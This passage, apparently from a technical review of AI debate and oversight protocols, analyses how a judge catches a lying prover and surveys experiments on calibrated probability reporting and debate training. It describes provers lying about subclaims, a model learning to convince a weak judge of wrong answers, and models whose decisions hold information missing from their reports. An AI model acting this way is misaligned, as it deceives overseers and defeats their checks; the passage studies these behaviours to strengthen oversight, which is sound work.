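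The weights needn't be equal. Suppose a release is safe if the new function is correct and at least one of two alarms works, and Alice says all three subclaims are true. The smallest sensitive blocks are the function alone and the two alarms together. The best weights are 1 for the function and ½ for each alarm, so Bob checks the function half the time and each alarm a quarter of the time. If the release is unsafe, he checks a false answer with probability at least one half. If he checked all three equally often, he would catch a lie about the function only a third of the time.

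At the correct answers, fractional block sensitivity equals the stability bound from prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols accept the same honest arguments, but they treat obfuscated arguments differently. Suppose Alice claims that x is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor. The sensitivity is 10, so if the limit ρ is 4, she loses immediately and Bob never has to estimate where the factor is.

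### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice answers the current claim wrongly, and let S be the set of subclaims she also answers wrongly. S can't be empty, because the aggregator would return the correct answer if all her subclaim answers were correct, and the first check requires it to return her wrong answer. Reversing her answers on S makes them all correct, which reverses the aggregator's result, so S is a sensitive block.

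Bob's weights on S add up to at least 1, and his weights on all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. He therefore draws a subclaim in S with probability at least 1/ρ. Her answer to the new claim is then wrong too, and the same argument applies one level down. After d levels, the debate reaches a leaf that she has answered wrongly with probability at least

ρ^(−d),

unless she has already failed a check. An honest Alice never loses, provided that she can answer every subclaim and find splits with sensitivity at most ρ.

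With q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 3, one debate catches a false main answer with probability at least 1/64. If the overseer rejects her answer after a single loss, 191 debates catch a false answer with 95 percent probability. These debates take at most 191 human judgements, whereas checking every leaf takes 970,299.

Most of this saving comes from ruling out sensitive splits rather than from the weights. If Alice marks 66 of 99 subclaims as true at every level, a path chosen uniformly at random from all 99 at each level would still end at a lie with probability at least (17/99)³, or about 1 in 198.

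The calculation assumes that the human judge is always right about a leaf. If the judge makes a random mistake on 1 percent of leaves, an honest Alice gets through 191 debates without a loss only 15 percent of the time. The overseer could tolerate a few losses, but would then have to distinguish an honest Alice, who loses 1 percent of debates, from a lying one, who loses perhaps only 2.5 percent. Doing that with a 5 percent chance of error either way takes about 760 debates. Asking several reviewers about each leaf would also help if their mistakes are independent.

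### A limit on every such protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, known only through its answers to particular questions. They assume that every leaf has a different question and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers.

Treat the judge and an honest Bob as one checker that sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice and obtains m human answers. The packing problem supplies a way to draw a sensitive block of leaves at random so that each leaf is in it with probability at most ρ^(−d). Whatever the checker's habits, there must then be some block that it touches with probability at most mρ^(−d). Reversing the human answers in that block would reverse the correct verdict, but the checker would notice only if it asked about one of those leaves. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, it needs

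m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and 95 percent reliability, that is 58 answers, a little under a third of the 191 the protocol uses.

The limit counts both the answers the judge collects and those Bob works out by predicting what a human would say, so it doesn't contradict results that count only the judge's effort. For example, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that with all-powerful debaters, the number of bits a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

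An overseer could avoid the limit by knowing something about how human answers relate to one another. Li and colleagues doubt that the strongest methods of this kind will apply to human judgement, because they would require something like reading the code behind it.

### How the guarantees compare

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice states | A probability for every step | Subclaims, and bets against Bob's estimates | Subclaims, each marked true or false |
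| Bob must | Find a wrongly reported step | Estimate a joint distribution that Alice can't beat | Check sensitivity and draw at random |
| Strategic guarantee | An honest debater usually wins against any opponent | Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice committing first | Honesty is dominant for an Alice who has a suitable argument |
| Applies to | Each question | The average over training questions | Each question |
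| Effect of many subclaims | Debaters work through all q^d leaves | Bound on Bob's size grows with q·2^(3q) | Mild for simple aggregators |

The last row determines how many subclaims a claim can be split into. With 99 subclaims, the estimator's joint distribution would have about 6 × 10²⁹ entries. In sampling debate, Alice marks 99 answers, and Bob can find his weights by counting if the aggregator is a majority vote. But the linear program for the weights can have a constraint for almost every one of the 2^99 sets of subclaims, and if the aggregator is irregular, there may be no shortcut.

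### Dominance and training

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is accurate for Alice when she knows the answers and has a split that passes the sensitivity check, because she then wins every debate. Bob's strategy of drawing a subclaim at random is not dominant, because if Alice always lies about the first subclaim, he does better by always picking that one. Random drawing does guarantee him a minimum chance of winning against every possible Alice. He can also follow it without knowing her strategy, whereas the estimator in prover-estimator debate needs to know the prover's.

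Honesty also stops being Alice's dominant strategy when her only honest argument is too sensitive. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so her main answer is true. If she marks only those 50, she loses at once. If she falsely marks 16 more, the sensitivity falls to 3.88 and she passes. In a tree with one level, Bob then catches her with probability 16/66, so lying wins 76 percent of the time. Repeated debates would expose her, but she would still have no way to win honestly. The overseer could let her decline such questions without a loss.

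Li and colleagues claim that dominant strategies are easier to reach by training, but they report no experiment to support this. Guan and Hou had trouble training prover-estimator debate on a small model, but they didn't try random sampling, so their results don't show whether it would have worked better.

Training is still likely to be easier here. When the aggregator is an explicit function, Bob needs no opinion about any subclaim, so an ordinary program could play his part. Alice would then train against fixed rules, which would eliminate the cycles that can arise when both debaters are learning.

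Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful. One of their protocols applies when the prover has limited computing power and the computation's result would stay the same despite any errors in a fraction ε of the human answers. A judge can then check a single prover with a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. If the result depends on every answer, random checks can't work, because one unchecked error might reverse it. Their method requires a full description of the computation in advance, while Alice can build her tree during the debate.

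The training signal can be weak even with a fixed opponent or dominance. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a lie may reduce Alice's chance of winning by only 1/64. Until Alice learns to find insensitive splits, she loses every debate whichever answer she gives, so the reward doesn't favour the right answer.

### What stated probabilities still add

Sampling debate gives Alice no way to say that she is unsure. Suppose she gives A and B independent probabilities of 0.6, so the payroll release is safe with probability 0.36. If she answers "safe" and marks both as true, Bob checks one of them and she wins with probability 0.6. If she answers "unsafe" and marks only B as false, Bob checks B and she wins with probability 0.4. A single debate therefore rewards the answer she considers less likely. If the overseer runs four debates and one loss defeats her, "safe" succeeds with probability 0.39 and "unsafe"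 becomes the better answer.

Even then, the overseer learns only yes or no. To release software when the probability of safety is above 0.65, it needs a probability, which a reporter rewarded by a proper scoring rule can supply. The human verdicts in the debate can serve as the outcomes used for scoring. Honest reports on the leaves remain optimal as long as the reporter's numbers don't influence Alice's answers or Bob's draw, although any particular leaf will rarely be drawn.

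Probabilities can also help Bob find a lie sooner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking both debaters whether each step of an argument seems true and comparing the probabilities they assign to their answers. The overseer could let Bob use these comparisons to pick steps in half of the debates and have him pick at random in the other half. He may find the lie within a few debates if the comparisons are informative, but if they are worthless, the overseer needs 382 debates instead of 191 for the same 95 percent guarantee.

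## What language models do under these incentives

The guarantees in the earlier sections apply to reporters that maximize their expected reward. Language models learn from a limited number of noisy rewards, so only experiments can show how closely their reports follow the theory.

### Training on a proper score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to answer questions and state its confidence q in each answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. A correct answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². This is the same formula as the payment to a forecaster who buys shares in the overseer's project, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most likely and stating its honest probability that the answer is right.

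The reward needs a bonus for correctness as well as the Brier score, because under the Brier score alone a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and earn the maximum score. Replacing the Brier score with the log score wouldn't remove the incentive to answer wrongly, even with the bonus. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

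The training questions came from HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 examples and removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of them, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answers. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten confidence bands.

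| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The trained model's reports separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, despite the fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.621 would have almost no calibration error, and its average squared error would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model.

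The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A separate model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers also did well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. This is encouraging for the proposal to separate the actor from the critic, although this critic was trained with known answers.

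The benefit doesn't always carry over to new kinds of questions. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a Brier reward on trivia and search questions cut calibration error on similar questions from 42 to 16 percent. On grade-school mathematics problems, the trained model's error was 33 percent, compared with 32 percent for the untrained model. An entropy-based reward reduced the error on those problems to 3 percent, so unfamiliarity with mathematics alone doesn't explain the Brier result. Some other calibration rewards aren't proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) lists two recent ones and notes that neither necessarily gives the model an incentive to be calibrated.

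Forecasting real events is a harder test because the model has to find its own evidence. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched a news archive that ended at the forecast date and reported a probability for each possible outcome. It forecast most events on several dates and received a Brier reward for each forecast.

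After training, the model's squared error on 230 later events, summed over the possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have given an error of 0.771. The outcome the model rated most likely came true in 50.5 percent of forecasts, up from 41.6 percent. The trained model still did worse than the market's traders, scoring 0.40 below their average log score, compared with 0.73 below before training.

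Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to different models to separate the benefit of better searching from that of better reporting. With the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Articles that the trained model had found lowered the error of every model that read them, including models from other developers, but only by 0.011 to 0.016.

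Training on a proper score can therefore improve a model's probabilities, sometimes even on questions it wasn't trained on. But in these experiments the developers knew the correct answer to every training question, and they didn't reward the models for winning approval. The scores also don't show whether a model formed better beliefs or started to report its existing beliefs more honestly.

### Whether models act on their reports

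One way to look for a gap between a model's beliefs and its reports is to compare its stated probabilities with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models short patient descriptions and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

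If the model's report includes all its information about the patient's condition, its decision should add no information about it. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients but diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its reports.

Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions contained information missing from their reports in all 16 combinations of model and task. Using the decision along with the report reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15 percent for Llama-4 Scout and 5 or 6 percent for the other models. For DeepSeek-R1 and the low-reasoning GPT-5, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out an average reduction of zero.

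Random error in the reports could explain this, even if the models weren't hiding anything. A model's reports on the same patient typically varied by about 0.1 between attempts. If a model acts on a steady estimate but reports it with random error, its decisions will contain information that any single report lacks. Averaging repeated reports would reduce this effect.

The second test checked whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six were inconclusive, and Llama-4 Scout failed on the fever task. The tests assume almost nothing about the model's preferences, so a failure is informative. But a model that lied consistently in both its reports and its decisions could pass them.

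Yamin and colleagues also told the models that squared error would determine their score. For three of the four models, reports under this prompt differed from the ordinary reports about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt differed from each other. Llama-4 Scout's reports moved by 0.22, more than twice its usual variation of 0.10. No reward depended on the score, however, so this experiment measures sensitivity to wording. An overseer can't use such a prompt in place of training on a proper score.

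### Coherence across linked claims

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee. They treated a model's probabilities as prices in a market that uses the log score. If a model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

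Suppose a model gives the payroll subclaim B a probability of 0.7 and "B is false" a probability of 0.5. A trader can move the two prices to 0.604 and 0.396 and earn 0.043 whether B is true or false. The profit would be zero if the reports were 0.7 and 0.3. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Reports of 0.5 and 0.6 would produce a profit of 0.01.

They applied ten checks of this kind to forecasting models available in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58 percent of the questions taken from prediction markets. It failed on 41 percent when they checked whether P(A) times P(B given A) equalled P(A and B). It failed on only 24 percent when they checked P(A and B) alone, but that check is easier to pass because it accepts a range of values.

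Models that did better on the conditional check also tended to forecast better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. These figures come from a small group of models, and more capable models may be better at both tasks.

Repairing the reports was less useful. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini several linked questions, adjusted its answers as the arbitraging trader would, and used the adjusted probability for the original question. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the repair, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. This is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score over all the linked claims, but not a better score on each one.

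*Latent Coherence* tested seven models that were current in October 2026. Each model read a short set of records and estimated the probability of a claim X. In separate calls, it estimated the probability of an unstated fact z, such as whether a source was reliable, and the probability of X with z true and with z false. The answers should satisfy

P(X) = P(z)P(X | z) + P(not z)P(X | not z).

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points on average. All seven models did well on the simpler problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest on problems that resemble claim trees, where X is true only if several linked subclaims are all true and the records describe the evidence in words. For probabilities near one half, the average gaps on those problems were equivalent to about 4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5, 16 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20 for Claude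 Haiku 5.5. The gaps shrank when such problems stated every number, but Claude Haiku 5.5's was still about 9 points.

An overseer who finds a large gap between a model's direct answer and the probability computed from the parts still has to decide which to use. In these cases, the computed probability was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the direct answer was closer 72 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all cases, the computed probability did better no more than half the time for any of the seven models. Splitting a claim may make it easier to check, but it doesn't by itself make the probability more accurate.

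Asking the same question in different words can show whether a model's inconsistency is just noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction from one wording to the next, so averaging several answers would shrink them, while Gemini's persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning on the same question made no detectable difference for any model.

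The consistency of a model's probabilities also depends on how they are extracted. *Beyond Calibration* measured how far Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. The deviation was 0.293 when the probability came from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model stated a number.

Training on a proper score may improve coherence even without a separate reward for it. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, only one of which could be right, and added up the model's confidence in the different answers. After Brier training, the totals on HotpotQA clustered around 1. On other kinds of questions, the totals still exceeded 1, but by less than they did for the model trained only on correctness.

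### Training prover-estimator debate

In June 2026, Guan and Hou published the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou used GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 in place of a human judge, took several verdicts on each leaf and followed the majority. They ran three debates per question in each round of training. They updated the estimator every round to reduce its Brier penalty. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The prover earned reward for exposing bad estimates and for splits that led to correct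 answers.

Neither player clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 without a trend, and its Brier score fluctuated, though perhaps slightly less than in a run without training. The prover changed little from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3B and 8B parameters also had unstable Brier scores, with prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

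Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. The prover updated at most 20 times in a 100-round run, and the penalty kept it close to its starting point. The abstract describes agents settling into strategies that exploit the estimator, but a prover that has hardly changed hasn't settled into a new strategy. Guan and Hou also describe two comparison systems, a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate, but report no results for either.

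In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator loses whatever the prover wins. Guan and Hou instead gave their estimator a proper score, which gives it a better reason to report its beliefs but changes the game the theorems describe. Their estimator also gave separate probabilities for the subclaims instead of a joint distribution. The training labels may have been poor too, because the verdict on a leaf determined the labels for claims further up the path. In the payroll tree, for example, finding A true wouldn't show that C is true.

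Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, their trees shallow and their leaf verdicts noisy. They built no obfuscated arguments, so the experiment couldn't test whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for. They also write that larger versions might provide a better test, which is in tension with their claim that scale isn't the explanation. They do show that small models need much better splits and labels before the incentives can have any effect. No replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

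A larger experiment with ordinary debate had more success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticized it. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

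This worked only after some adjustment. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words and cut the learning rate to a quarter of its earlier value. Their results show that two competing language models can learn something useful from each other by gradient-based training, but they don't test prover-estimator debate, because the debates had no claim tree and no stated probabilities.

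### From an equilibrium to a trained policy

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. An equilibrium theorem compares finished strategies, but a developer has to reach the equilibrium through training updates, and even a correct reward can produce the wrong update.

Ye and colleagues give an example from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several reports on the same question and standardizes their scores. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn two critics' scores into a winner-take-all contest. It also distorts a single model's reports, because the spread of the scores depends on whether the claim turns out to be true.

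Suppose a model believes a claim with probability 0.7 and its reports cluster closely around that number. Under the Brier score, the spread is proportional to 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. Dividing by the spread therefore gives true outcomes too much weight, and with a large group of reports, training pushes the model toward

(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.84.

Once the reports reach 0.84, the same calculation gives a new target of about 0.93, and the target keeps rising until the model reports certainty. In matched training runs, Ye and colleagues found that the division made the probabilities steadily worse, mainly by making them too extreme. The outcome the model rated most likely came true about as often with the division as without it, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

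In debate, a prover may also be rewarded too rarely to learn. It can learn to split claims well only if it sometimes does so by chance and gets a higher reward when it does. If its subclaims are unrelated to the main claim, the verdict on a leaf is mostly noise. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from their judge to make the reward less noisy. Even so, a critic whose reward used the correct answers was slow to learn to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was too noisy and too hard to sway.

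The theorems also require an estimator that responds almost optimally to the prover. Suppose the estimator assigns a probability of 0.5 to every claim, as the 3B model nearly did in the sample debate. Under the revised payoffs, the prover then gets the same opening reward and the same choice of later bets whether its answer is true or false. It can earn more reward by learning which leaves are true, but it has no incentive to answer the main question honestly.

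Guan and Hou trained the estimator more often than the prover, which gives the estimator time to adapt. This imitates the order of play in a Stackelberg game, but each prover update is still computed as if the current estimator were fixed, without accounting for how it will respond. In Conitzer's small game, a Row player who learned this way would always move toward U and miss the gain from committing to D. The original protocol avoids this problem because it is zero-sum, but Guan and Hou's payoffs are not, so the order of play could matter there.

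For the next attempt, Guan and Hou suggest starting with leaf claims that a program can check, then collecting coherent splits and training the estimator on them until its scores improve on new subclaims. The prover and estimator would train together only after that, with many estimator updates for each prover update. Deep trees with hidden flaws would come last, once training is stable enough that a failure would be evidence about the protocol.
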